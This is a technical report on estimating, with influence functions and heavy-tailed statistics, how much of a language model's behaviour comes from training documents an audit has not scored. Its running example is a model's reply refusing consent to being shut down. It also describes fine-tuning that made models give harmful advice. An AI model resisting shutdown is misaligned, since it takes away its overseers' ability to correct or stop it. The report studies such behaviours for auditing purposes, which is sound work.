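# Estimating how much of an AI model's behavior comes from training documents an audit has not found

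## The question an audit of training data has to answer

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each document in a language model's training text contributed to something the model does. If a model gives dangerous instructions, an auditor might use these methods to find the text that led it to do so. The methods require a lot of computation and training collections are huge, so the auditor can score only a small part of the text and has to estimate the contribution of the rest. This is difficult because a few documents may matter far more than the others, and a small sample will probably miss them.

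*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "training data auditing" to mean testing, from a model's outputs, whether particular documents were in its training set. In this report, the auditor already has the training set and wants to know how its documents affected the model's behavior.

### A corpus of 1,000 documents

Suppose a model learned from 1,000 documents, and one of them supplies half of the push toward a harmful answer. The other 999 supply the rest in equal parts. If each of those 999 contributes one unit, the single document contributes 999 units and the total is 1,998.

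An auditor who measures 50 documents chosen at random has a 5 percent chance of including the exceptional one. In the other 95 percent of audits, the auditor finds one unit in each document, multiplies the average by 1,000 and estimates a total of 1,000 units, which is half the true total. The auditor would naturally conclude that the push is weak and evenly spread, and that removing any single document would be pointless, even though deleting the exceptional document would halve the total.

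An auditor whose sample includes the exceptional document also gets the total wrong. That sample adds up to 1,048 units, which scales up to 20,960, more than ten times the true total of 1,998. Every audit gives a wrong total, but statisticians call the procedure unbiased because the overestimates and underestimates cancel on average, making the expected estimate exactly 1,998.

The 50 ordinary scores were all 1, so the auditor could not have inferred from them that exceptional documents existed. Statistics can help only when scores rise gradually (1, 3, 10, 40 and so on) to those of the exceptional documents, and the lower steps appear in the sample. Planted documents, which someone adds to the training text to change the model's behavior, may not fit this pattern.

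### Corpus, document, behavior, influence

The corpus is all the training text, and a document is any unit of it that receives its own score. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scored sequences of 512 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), so one long article could make several documents.

An audit has to define a behavior as something measurable, usually the log-probability that the model gives a particular reply to a particular prompt. For example, one reply that Grosse and colleagues studied came from an AI assistant that refused to consent when a user proposed shutting it down.

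The influence of a document is the estimated change in a chosen measure of the model's behavior from adding the document to the training data or removing it. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes this as the effect of adding one more copy of the document. Retraining a large model to measure the effect directly would cost far too much, so researchers approximate it, often with influence functions. On the scale that Grosse and colleagues used, an influence of 1 means that the extra copy raises the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. A reply that the model gave once in 1,000 attempts would then appear about once in 370.

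Some documents push the model away from the reply, so their influence is negative. Total positive influence is the sum over only the documents that push toward the reply, and the shares below are fractions of this total. Grosse and colleagues called this kind of sum a very crude measure. If thousands of documents push in random directions and mostly cancel out, counting only the positive influences exaggerates the importance of these documents and makes the strongest documents look less dominant than they are. Adding up influences also assumes that each document acts separately, which is false when documents matter only in groups.

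The scored sample is the set of documents whose influence the auditor has computed.

### Three ways to say how much is missing

The running example is a larger hypothetical audit, in which the auditor scores 5 million documents chosen at random from a corpus of 1 billion, or one in 200. Grosse and colleagues scanned a sample of about the same size. They acknowledged that they had probably missed sequences more influential than any they showed, because they had searched only a fraction of their corpus.

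One possible measure of how much this auditor has missed is the unscored share, the fraction of total positive influence that belongs to documents outside the scored sample. Under random sampling, every document has the same one-in-200 chance of selection, so the sample captures 0.5 percent of the influence on average, and the expected unscored share is 99.5 percent. This is true whether one document has most of the influence or all documents have equal influence, so an auditor who reports that 99.5 percent of the influence remains unexamined is only restating the size of the sample.

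An audit could also estimate the number of harmful documents left. Suppose 40 of the 5 million scored documents meet some definition of harmful text. Scaling up gives about 8,000 in the corpus, nearly all of them unscored, with a standard error of roughly 1,300. This estimate is fairly precise because each document counts only once, so no single document can change the total much. But a count gives the same weight to a document with no effect on the model's behavior as to one that supplies half the total influence. The behavior may also come from text that doesn't look harmful. For the shutdown reply, the most influential sequence that Grosse and colleagues found for their largest model was a piece of science fiction in which a lonely ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Another top sequence described living with chronic illness. A search for dangerous content is unlikely to flag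 either.

The undiscovered top share is the fraction of total positive influence held by documents more influential than any in the scored sample. In the corpus of 1,000 documents, it is one half if the auditor misses the exceptional document and zero otherwise. In the running example, the sample contains one in 200 of the corpus's documents, so on average about 200 documents in the corpus outrank the highest-scoring one in the sample. How unequal the influences are strongly affects how much influence those documents hold, but doesn't change their average number.

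An auditor needs this quantity to decide what to do next. If the 200 documents account for a thousandth of one percent of the influence, searching for them wastes money, and any remedy has to deal with broad kinds of text. If they account for a third, finding and removing them could change the model's behavior substantially. A low undiscovered top share means that no small group of unseen, stronger documents is responsible for much of the behavior, but it doesn't make the behavior any less dangerous.

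### Heavy tails

Whether 200 documents out of a billion can hold a large share depends on the shape of the distribution's upper end, or tail. Human height has a light tail. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* compares the tallest and shortest men on record, at 272 and 57 centimeters, a ratio of 4.8. For American towns, the ratio of the largest population to the smallest is at least 150,000.

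A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are common enough that a few of them can dominate the total, as they do with wealth but not with height. Taleb (2020) illustrates the difference in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. If two strangers have a combined height of 4.1 meters, the likeliest explanation is that both are about 2.05 meters tall, but if they have a combined wealth of $36 million, the likeliest split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. Document influence seems to be distributed more like wealth than like height. In one model that Grosse and colleagues examined, the top 1 percent of scanned sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence. The highest-ranked scores in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) also follow power laws.

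In a power law, the chance of exceeding a value x falls as a fixed power of x:

P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−a)

The number a is the tail index, which is smaller for heavier tails. Doubling the value divides the number of documents above it by eight when a is 3, but only by two when a is 1. Newman instead uses the exponent of the density, which is a + 1, and many statisticians use a shape parameter equal to 1/a.

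The variance is infinite when the tail index a is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite too when a is 1 or less. A corpus of a billion documents still has a finite total and average. But Newman explains that when the mean is infinite, the average can vary enormously from one sample to the next, because a sample occasionally includes a gigantic value. Even when the mean is finite, estimating it accurately may take an impractical amount of data. Taleb compares a bell curve with the power law behind the "80/20 rule", under which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land. An average of 30 observations from the bell curve is as stable as an average of 100 billion from the power law, which is a hundred times the number of documents in the running example.

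Newman also derives a formula for the top share, the fraction of the total that a stated top fraction holds. Written with the tail index, for a greater than 1, the top fraction p holds a share of

p^(1 − 1/a)

Newman's estimate for American wealth corresponds to an a of 1.1, at which the richest 20 percent hold about 86 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that every document in the running example has positive influence and that one power law covers them all. The 200 most influential documents are a fraction of 0.0000002 of the billion. They account for about 0.003 percent of the influence if a is 3, about 0.04 percent if a is 2, and several percent if a is 1.2, which is a very large share for so few documents. The unscored share is 99.5 percent in all of these cases.

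### Reasoning past the largest score

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies unusually large or small values and estimates the probability of values more extreme than any yet observed. Its methods rely on the mathematical result that a single family of curves closely approximates most familiar distributions above a high enough threshold, whatever their shape below it.

Taleb points out that the worst flood on record exceeded the previous worst when it came, so engineers who build flood defenses are mistaken to treat the record as the limit. An auditor makes the same mistake by treating the highest score in a sample as the highest in the corpus. Extreme value theory cannot supply the missing data. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) stress in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that a region without observations contains no information,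 and that any guarantee about it needs further assumptions. The auditor's main assumption is that the unseen documents continue the pattern of the highest scores in the sample.

Researchers have already applied this kind of reasoning to language models, though to users' queries rather than training documents. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each of a small set of queries was to draw out a bad response, fitted a line to the ten highest values, and predicted the worst case in a much larger set. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 percent of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) likewise used extreme value theory to predict average and worst-case harm on untested queries.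 Jones and colleagues could check each forecast because they had generated 100,000 queries for each substance they tested. An auditor would have to score all billion documents to do the same check, which would make the forecast unnecessary.

An audit of the running example would go through five steps:

1. Score. The auditor chooses a measure of the behavior and a method for computing influence. The cost of the method limits how many documents the audit can cover.
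2. Sample. A random draw gives every document the same inclusion probability, meaning the chance that the design selects it, which here is 0.5 percent. The auditor could instead use a proxy score, a cheap signal such as word overlap with the harmful reply, to look where influential documents are likely to be. The estimates must then correct for that preference.
3. Fit the tail. The auditor takes the 500 highest scores, the top 0.01 percent of the sample, and estimates the tail index from them. The lowest of these scores serves as the threshold, the value above which the power law is supposed to hold.
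4. Extrapolate. If 500 of 5 million scored documents reach the threshold, about 100,000 in the whole corpus should do so. From the fitted tail the auditor estimates how much influence the 99,500 unscored ones hold, and how much of that belongs to documents above the highest score.
5. Check. The auditor moves the threshold to see whether the answer changes, and predicts the top of a fresh sample before scoring it.

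Grosse and colleagues carried out the first three steps on a model with 52 billion parameters, including a fit to the top 500 sequences. They also extrapolated, but only to estimate how many sequences they would have to scan to find ones as influential as those they found by filtering for word overlap. No published audit appears to have completed all five steps on a large pretraining corpus, the text used in a model's first and longest stage of training, and estimated the undiscovered top share. Support for the remaining steps comes from statistical theory and from their use in other fields.

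## Measuring how much one document drives a behavior

Influence functions approximate a document's influence by estimating the effect of giving the document slightly more weight in training. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training text. Extra weight on one document would shift the parameters a little, making a harmful reply slightly more or less likely. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

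### Computing one score

Grosse and colleagues approximate the influence of a document z on a behavior measure f with the formula

influence ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the trained parameters and L for the loss. An auditor works through it from left to right:

1. Choose f, a number that rises as the behavior becomes more likely, such as the log-probability of a reply.
2. Compute its gradient, ∇f(θ), a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which f rises as that parameter increases.
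3. Multiply the list by (G + λI)⁻¹, the approximate inverse Hessian. G is a table of curvature: it describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus rises when the parameters move away from their current values. The inverse gives more weight to directions in which the parameters move easily. The damping term λI adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which prevents division by zero.
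4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the document, ∇L(z, θ), and take the dot product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

The curvature step can reverse the ranking of two documents, as an example with a two-parameter model shows. In this example, the gradient of the reply's log-probability is (2, 1), training on document A changes the parameters by (3, 0), and training on document B changes them by (0, 1). Without the curvature step, A scores 6 and B scores 1. But if the rest of the corpus strongly constrains the first parameter, so that the damped curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, A scores 6/4 = 1.5 and B scores 1/0.5 = 2.

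The formula gives a rate of change per unit of extra weight, and one more copy of a document in a corpus of N adds a weight of only 1/N. Grosse and colleagues scaled their scores to a single copy, so a score of 1 means that one more copy adds 1 to the reply's log-probability. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 raises the probability by about a tenth. The formula is a linear approximation around the current model, so it predicts equal and opposite effects for adding and removing a document.

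The curvature step is the hardest because G is too large to store. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it has 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns. Older methods approach the answer through repeated corrections, often thousands of them, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a much simpler approximation of G. EK-FAC treats each layer of the network as independent of the others. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming signals are statistically independent of the error signals that training sends back. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, this assumption lets two tables of 100 million entries each replace one table of 10 quadrillion.

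The two small tables define a set of directions in which the layer's parameters can move. The "eigenvalue correction" measures the curvature along each direction from sampled gradients. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes the full operation as rotating a gradient into these directions, rescaling each component by the damped inverse curvature along its direction, and rotating the result back.

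The independence assumptions are only roughly true. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that the resulting error persists no matter how much data the auditor uses to fit the tables. Their method avoids curvature by making many small random changes to the parameters and recording how consistently the document's loss falls when the behavior measure rises. This replaces the error from the independence assumptions with sampling error, since the number of random changes is limited.

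Grosse and colleagues also excluded the parameters of the attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, so their scores omit any influence that passes through them. They scored pretrained models, before the further training that produces an assistant. Their results therefore concern how a model first became able to give a reply, and they don't explain why the finished assistant gives that reply rather than another.

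### Turning a risky behavior into a number

The log-probability of a single reply is a narrow measure of a risky behavior. A model can word the same dangerous advice in many ways, and the log-probability of one wording depends on its grammar and format as well as its danger. An average over many prompts depends less on any single wording. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, using the mean log-probability of suitable replies to 300 such questions.

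Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, needed a measure for something broader. Their models gave harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, on bad advice about a single subject. The share of harmful answers has no usable gradient, because a judge's verdict on a finished text doesn't change smoothly with the parameters. The log-probability of each answer does. So the researchers sampled 10 answers to each of 44 questions and had another language model rate how well each answer fitted human values, from 0 to 9. They then used the ratings to weight the gradients. Written so that f rises with harmfulness, the calculation is:

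∇f = sum over answers of (average rating for the question − rating of the answer) × ∇ log p(answer)

If two answers to a question receive ratings of 2 and 8, their weights are +3 and −3. Whatever the answers share, such as being in English or offering advice, largely cancels out, leaving the difference between a harmful answer and a harmless one.

A matched pair of texts can serve the same purpose on a smaller scale. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) subtracted a document's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on a nearly identical correct one. An auditor studying the reply that refused a shutdown could subtract each document's influence on a reply that consented from its influence on the refusal.

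The choice of measure affects which documents rank high. Sindlinger and colleagues cite experiments by Kowal and colleagues in which the usual likelihood measure found text related to generic concepts in the prompt, while a measure built around the trait of interest found text with that trait more directly. An example in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) may show the same problem. They fine-tuned a model on a mixture of harmful and harmless instructions, and it then explained how to commit insider trading. One method ranked a text on ways to recycle paper as the most influential example. That text and the model's answer were both numbered lists, so the text may have scored well for its format.

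The choice of questions mattered less in Paulo and colleagues' experiments. Gradients from half of their questions worked as well as gradients from all of them, and those from one type of question worked reasonably well for other types. Influence also did not simply depend on how harmful a text looked. In a mixture of good and bad advice, a harmfulness classifier separated the two almost perfectly and influence scores did so less well, but filtering by influence changed the model's behavior at least as much as filtering with the classifier.

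Averaging influence across questions can hide the extreme documents an audit is looking for. If a document affects only one of 44 questions, averaging divides its influence by 44, and the distribution may look more even than it is for that question alone. An undiscovered top share therefore applies only to the measure used to calculate it.

### The cost of scoring a corpus

An auditor fits EK-FAC once per model and does the curvature step once per behavior, but has to compute a gradient for every document, which takes about as much computation as training on that document once. Scoring a whole corpus therefore costs about as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars for 2023 models. Storing the gradients doesn't help, because they are so large that reading them from disk takes longer than recomputing them.

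A document's gradient doesn't depend on the behavior, however, so many behaviors can share one pass through the corpus. Grosse and colleagues compressed each behavior's gradient so that hundreds fit in memory, with negligible error in the final scores. They could then compare each document's gradient with all of these before discarding it. Sharing a pass lowers the cost per behavior but not the cost of the pass. If pretraining on the billion documents of the running example cost $10 million, scoring all of them would cost about the same, and scoring the 5 million in the sample would cost about $50,000.

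Even researchers with small models score only a sample of the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on at most 5.6 billion tokens, a tiny corpus by current standards, but scored only a sample of 5 million sentences. Kreer and colleagues' method has no fitting stage, but it runs every document through the model again for each random change to the parameters, so a full scan still takes too much compute.

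### Checking scores by retraining

The most direct way to check a document's score is to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the two models. This is expensive, and a different random start or document order also changes the model, sometimes by more than removing one document does. Researchers therefore usually remove many documents at once. Paulo and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring examples or a random set of the same size, and retrained 12 times for each removal, using four random starts and three document orders. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the behavior more than removing random ones, as it should if the scores are useful.

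The linear datamodeling score tests influence scores using many overlapping subsets of the training data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies it to GPT-2 with 100 training runs, each on a different half of the data. For each test passage, the researchers add up the influence scores of the documents in each half and check whether the sums rank the 100 runs in the same order as the actual losses.

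Grosse and colleagues compared their influence scores with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead of with retraining. The classical theory of influence functions assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters, but large models stop training earlier, and many settings may fit the data equally well. Under these conditions, influence functions approximate the PBRF. To compute it, a researcher adjusts the finished model to predict one document better, with penalties for changing its outputs on the training data and for moving its parameters far. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats an influence score as the model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without that sentence.

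In tests on 500 random training examples, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the slower iterative method did, and better than a dot product without the curvature step. The largest language model in these tests had 810 million parameters, compared with 52 billion in the main study. Grosse and colleagues left open how well the PBRF itself captures the effects of training.

These checks reveal little about the tail. The auditor fits a power law to the top 0.01 percent of documents, and a random set of 500 would contain one of those in only about one test out of 20. Many tests also compare only rankings, which can be perfect even when the tail is badly wrong. If every score were the square root of the true influence, the documents would be in the right order but the tail index would be twice its true value. In the running example, raising the index from 1.2 to 2.4 would cut the share of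 the 200 most influential documents from about 8 percent to about 0.01 percent.

### Accuracy on large language models

Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions perform poorly on large language models in most settings. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmful and harmless examples and checked how often the top-ranked example for a harmful reply was itself harmful. When half of the examples were harmful, the rate was 92.5 to 95 percent, depending on the method. With 20 harmful examples among 250, it fell to between 0.1 and 7.3 percent. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the training example and the reply, stayed at about 98 percent. The drop is worrying for an auditor of a pretraining corpus, where harmful text may be far rarer than 20 in 250.

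Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of influence functions to errors in the curvature step, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and a mismatch between parameters and behavior. They argue that damping can make the inverse curvature nearly the same in every direction, so that this compute-heavy step adds almost nothing. They also found that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters by the same distance, although only the harmful examples made the model comply with dangerous requests. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because two moves of equal length can have very different effects, and the formula accounts for that by including the gradient of the behavior. Li and colleagues also didn't test EK-FAC, and they assumed that the harmful examples were the most influential.

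Sindlinger and colleagues tested that kind of assumption. They trained pairs of small GPT-2-style models, one with and one without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, to confirm that the model learned it from those sentences. The sentences with high influence scores were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact.

Luo and colleagues found a sharper split between finding influential examples and predicting the effect of removing them. In four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they took the fine-tuning examples at either end of the influence ranking, usually 2.5 percent of the data, and either deleted them or doubled their weight. The effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction. But rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the models' behavior strongly, and more than rewriting random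 examples did. The scores therefore identified examples that could change the behavior but failed to predict the effects of removal, which an auditor would add up to get a total.

Paulo and colleagues did get the expected effect from their removals. They removed 20 percent of the data, eight times as large a share, from a set made up entirely of bad advice, and averaged their results over 12 runs. These differences may explain why their results were clearer.

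Some of the error comes from assuming the wrong training rule. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow the steps of training instead of relying on the final model alone. Most of these methods assume a simple training rule, but almost all modern language models use AdamW, which adjusts the step size of each parameter according to earlier gradients. The researchers compared the methods' scores with the real effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For GPT-2, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate (the size of the training steps). For Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. Larger steps made the scores less accurate. In small image classifiers, accuracy also fell when more training followed the example, because errors accumulate.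 If the same holds in pretraining, scores are least reliable for documents the model saw early.

### Errors that change the shape of the tail

Estimates of the undiscovered top share depend on a few hundred of the highest scores, so an error that hardly matters for the average document can make the estimates badly wrong.

Influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing the documents that matter most. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) traces this to the curvature step. The curvature of the loss includes the document's own contribution, which limits how far the parameters move. Removing the document also removes that contribution, so the parameters move further than the formula predicts. In logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no predictions, dividing the score by 1 − h corrects most of the error, where h is the document's leverage, a number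 between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model's fit to the document depends on that document alone. The correction is about 1 percent when h is 0.01 and tenfold when h is 0.9. In a test on an image classifier with a mislabeled picture added to its training data, ordinary influence scores underestimated the effect of removing the picture, and the rescaled scores came much closer.

When the most influential documents also have high leverage, uncorrected scores place them too close together at the top of the distribution. The auditor then overestimates the tail index and underestimates the undiscovered top share. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) prove for a version of logistic regression that recalculating the curvature after removal is much more accurate than reusing the original curvature when the parameters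 greatly outnumber the removed documents. Their proof assumes far more training examples than parameters and a loss with a single minimum. Large language models don't meet these conditions, so the size of the underestimate for them is uncertain.

Compressing gradients can also flatten the tail. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a popular method that reduces each gradient to a much shorter list of random combinations of its entries. Highly influential examples stay separate from weak ones, which helps an auditor who only wants to find the influential ones, although the exact ranking can change a great deal. But compression shrinks the theoretical bound on strong scores more than the bound on weak ones. If the short list is a hundredth of the original length, the bound falls a hundredfold for a closely related example and tenfold for an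 unrelated one.

A document that the model predicts badly tends to have a large gradient, which can inflate its influence score for every behavior. Liu and Yang (2024) found in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* that the error in influence estimates for a digit classifier grew in proportion to the size of the gradient. When they traced personal details that language models had leaked, the top-ranked documents often contained tokens with large gradients, and retraining without those documents sometimes changed almost nothing.

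Grosse and colleagues may have run into the same problem. Sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the reply. The researchers marked these sequences as spurious but didn't know whether the influence was an error or a real effect. Some of the sequences had very high scores, so a tail estimate can depend on whether the auditor keeps them. A careful audit would report the estimate with and without them.

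A common remedy is to divide out the size of the gradients and compare only their directions, as Sindlinger et al. and Paulo et al. did. This can improve a ranking, but it makes the scores useless for estimating a heavy tail. A normalized score cannot exceed 1, so no document can appear a thousand times as influential as one that scores 0.01, and the sum of the scores no longer approximates a total effect.

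Random noise can create extreme scores too. When Paulo and colleagues computed scores from different training runs of the same model, the scores correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85. Part of the disagreement reflects real differences between the trained models, and the rest is measurement error. The highest of 5 million noisy scores is probably high partly by chance, so the top scores in a ranking tend to overstate true influence.

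Noise in influence estimates can distort the measured tail index, depending on how the noise is distributed. Noise that follows a bell curve doesn't produce a heavy tail. The largest of 5 million such errors would be only about 1.4 times the 500th largest, whereas in a power law with a tail index of 1.2 the ratio is typically above 100. Errors that grow with the size of the gradient are a bigger problem, because they may be heavy-tailed. Suppose that true influences have a tail index of 3 and independent errors have an index of 1.5. Far enough into the tail, most of the largest estimates are due to error, so the auditor measures an index of about 1.5 and predicts a large undiscovered share that doesn't exist.

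The auditor can partly check the ranking by scoring the top 500 documents again with curvature tables fitted to different text. Documents that ranked high because of errors in the first tables should drop, while those with real influence should stay near the top. The check will not remove errors that both rounds share, such as scores inflated by large gradients.

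## How unequal document influence is in measured models

Two studies have scored the influence of millions of pretraining documents on large language models and reported how unequal the scores are. Both found heavy tails, but based on their figures, the 200 strongest documents in the running example could hold anywhere from less than a hundredth of one percent to a quarter of the positive influence. Part of this range may reflect real differences between behaviors, and part comes from an ambiguity in how the earlier study reported its results. Fine-tuning experiments provide a separate check, because their datasets are small enough for researchers to retrain the model many times.

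### The first measurement

In their scan of more than 5 million sequences with the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues studied eight queries, each a prompt and a reply. They fitted several standard distributions to the 500 highest influence scores for each query. For most queries, a power law fit better than the alternatives, which included the exponential and Weibull distributions, whose tails fall faster than any power law.

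The researchers then tested whether the power law fitted well in its own right. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. The p-value is the fraction of artificial samples drawn from the fitted curve that have a larger gap. A low p-value means the real data fit worse than chance would explain. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, proposed rejecting the power law unless the p-value is above 0.1. The p-value was 0.92 for the reply that refused a shutdown and above 0.4 for four other queries. It was 0.01 for two queries, which Grosse and colleagues counted as rejections, and 0.10 for one, right at the limit.

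Passing the test is only weak evidence for a power law. Clauset and colleagues point out that it shows only that the data are consistent with one, and they recommend also comparing the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve. Grosse and colleagues did not include the log-normal in their comparison. Over a range of 500 scores, a log-normal can look much like a power law, but its tail falls faster further out, where an auditor needs the forecast.

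The top-share figures come from a smaller model, with 22 billion parameters. In that model, the top 1 percent of sequences held 12 to 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the query. If half of 5 million scanned sequences have positive scores, the top 1 percent contains 25,000 sequences, so even a share of 52 percent doesn't mean that a few documents dominate.

Grosse and colleagues concluded from the sizes of the individual influence scores that the model had learned its replies from many sequences together, not from one or a few. None of the eight queries had a sequence with an influence above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The researchers compared these scores with the information content of the replies, which is the negative natural logarithm of a reply's probability. A reply with a probability of one in a billion has an information content of about 21, so a sequence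 that adds 0.1 to its log-probability explains very little of it.

Single sequences had much higher scores in their smallest model, which had 810 million parameters, than in the 52-billion-parameter model. For a joke reply in which Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada, the sequence that the researchers displayed for the small model scored 2.57, and the one for the larger model scored 0.096. For a reply about trading helpfulness against harmlessness, the scores were 0.68 and 0.13. The lower scores mean that adding another copy of the strongest sequence found would change the larger model's reply less. They don't by themselves mean that influence is more equal, because dividing every score by ten leaves all the shares unchanged.

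### Two readings of the exponents

Grosse and colleagues gave the fitted exponent α for three of the eight queries: 2.1 for one about paperclips, 2.28 for the shutdown refusal and 2.57 for one labeled "water". These numbers could be tail indices or density exponents, which are larger than tail indices by 1, and the paper contains evidence for both interpretations.

The formula printed in the paper implies that the probability of a score above x is

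P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−α)

where x_min is the threshold. In this formula α is the tail index, so the shutdown query would have a tail index of 2.28. But the paper also states that the nth moment is infinite when α is less than n + 1, and that the standard deviation is therefore infinite for all three queries. (The first moment is the mean, and the second determines the standard deviation.) That cannot be true of a tail index of 2.28, because the variance is infinite only when the tail index is 2 or less. It is true of a density exponent of 2.28. In that case the three tail indices are 1.1, 1.28 and 1.57.

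Other details suggest that the exponents are density exponents. Clauset and colleagues, whose test the researchers used, define α through the density, and in their version of the formula above the power is −α + 1. Grosse and colleagues also require α to be greater than 1. A density needs this for its probabilities to add up to 1, whereas the printed formula works for any positive α. The most likely explanation is that the printed formula is missing the "+ 1". But the researchers may have fitted tail indices and then applied the wrong rule for the moments.

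The appendix on goodness of fit doesn't settle the question, because it lists p-values but no exponents. It does show that the test rejected the power law for two queries, including "water", so the exponent for that query is unreliable on either reading. Sampling error is too small to matter here. With 500 scores, the standard error for the shutdown query, using the formula from Clauset and colleagues, is about 0.06 if the tail index is 1.28 and about 0.1 if it is 2.28.

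The table applies the top-share formula, p^(1 − 1/a), to both readings. It assumes that a single power law covers all documents with positive influence.

| Query | Printed exponent | Tail index | Share of the top 1 percent | Share of the top 200 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 2.1, as a density exponent | 1.1 | 66% | 25% |
| Paperclips | 2.1, as a tail index | 2.1 | 9% | 0.03% |
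| Shutdown | 2.28, as a density exponent | 1.28 | 37% | 3% |
| Shutdown | 2.28, as a tail index | 2.28 | 8% | 0.02% |
| Water | 2.57, as a density exponent | 1.57 | 19% | 0.4% |
| Water | 2.57, as a tail index | 2.57 | 6% | 0.008% |

For the shutdown query, the top 200 documents' share of influence is about 200 times as large under one reading of the exponent as under the other. An auditor who used the paper's exponent without noticing the ambiguity could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about whether to keep searching.

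The measured shares again seem to fit better if the printed numbers are density exponents rather than tail indices. The top 1 percent of sequences held 12 to 52 percent of the influence. The printed numbers predict 6 to 9 percent if they are tail indices, which is entirely below the measured range, and 19 to 66 percent if they are density exponents, which mostly overlaps with it. But this comparison is weaker than the ranges suggest, because the shares come from the 22-billion-parameter model and the exponents from the 52-billion-parameter one. The exponents also describe only the top 0.01 percent of sequences, and a power law that holds there may not hold for the rest of the top 1 percent.

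The highest scores can hold a large share of the influence even when the tail is not very heavy. Suppose that 90 percent of the positive scores are close to zero and the other 10 percent follow a power law with a tail index of 2.28. The top 1 percent of all positive scores is then the top 10 percent of those that follow the power law, and it holds about 27 percent of the influence. It would hold about 8 percent if all the positive scores followed that power law. Something like this may well happen in practice, since most pretraining text probably has almost nothing to do with any particular reply.

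The ambiguity also affects the conclusion that no single sequence explains a reply, because Grosse and colleagues could judge only the sequences they had scanned. In the running example, the corpus is 200 times as large as the sample. Under a power law with tail index a, the corpus's strongest document would typically be 200^(1/a) times as strong as the sample's, which is about 10 times if a is 2.28 and about 60 times if a is 1.28. If the highest score in the sample were 0.1, the highest in the corpus would typically be about 1 in the first case and about 6 in the second. At a score of 6, one more copy of the document would make the reply about 400 times as likely, although the linear approximation behind the scores would be unreliable for so large a change.

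### A second scan, on arithmetic and facts

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* used nearly the same procedure on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers scored 5 million 512-token documents on each of 80 queries. Half of the queries were factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and half were short mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They divided each score by the information content of the reply to make long and short replies comparable. This changes the size of a query's scores but not how unequal they are.

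The researchers plotted the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of the rank for the top 500 documents and fitted a straight line. In a power law with tail index a, the score at rank r is proportional to r^(−1/a), so the line has slope −1/a, and a steeper line means a heavier tail. Average slopes for different groups of queries ranged from −0.32 to −0.38, corresponding to tail indices of about 3.1 to 2.6. The standard deviation would be finite at any of these values. If one of these power laws held across the running example's billion documents, the top 200 would account for less than 0.01 percent of the influence.

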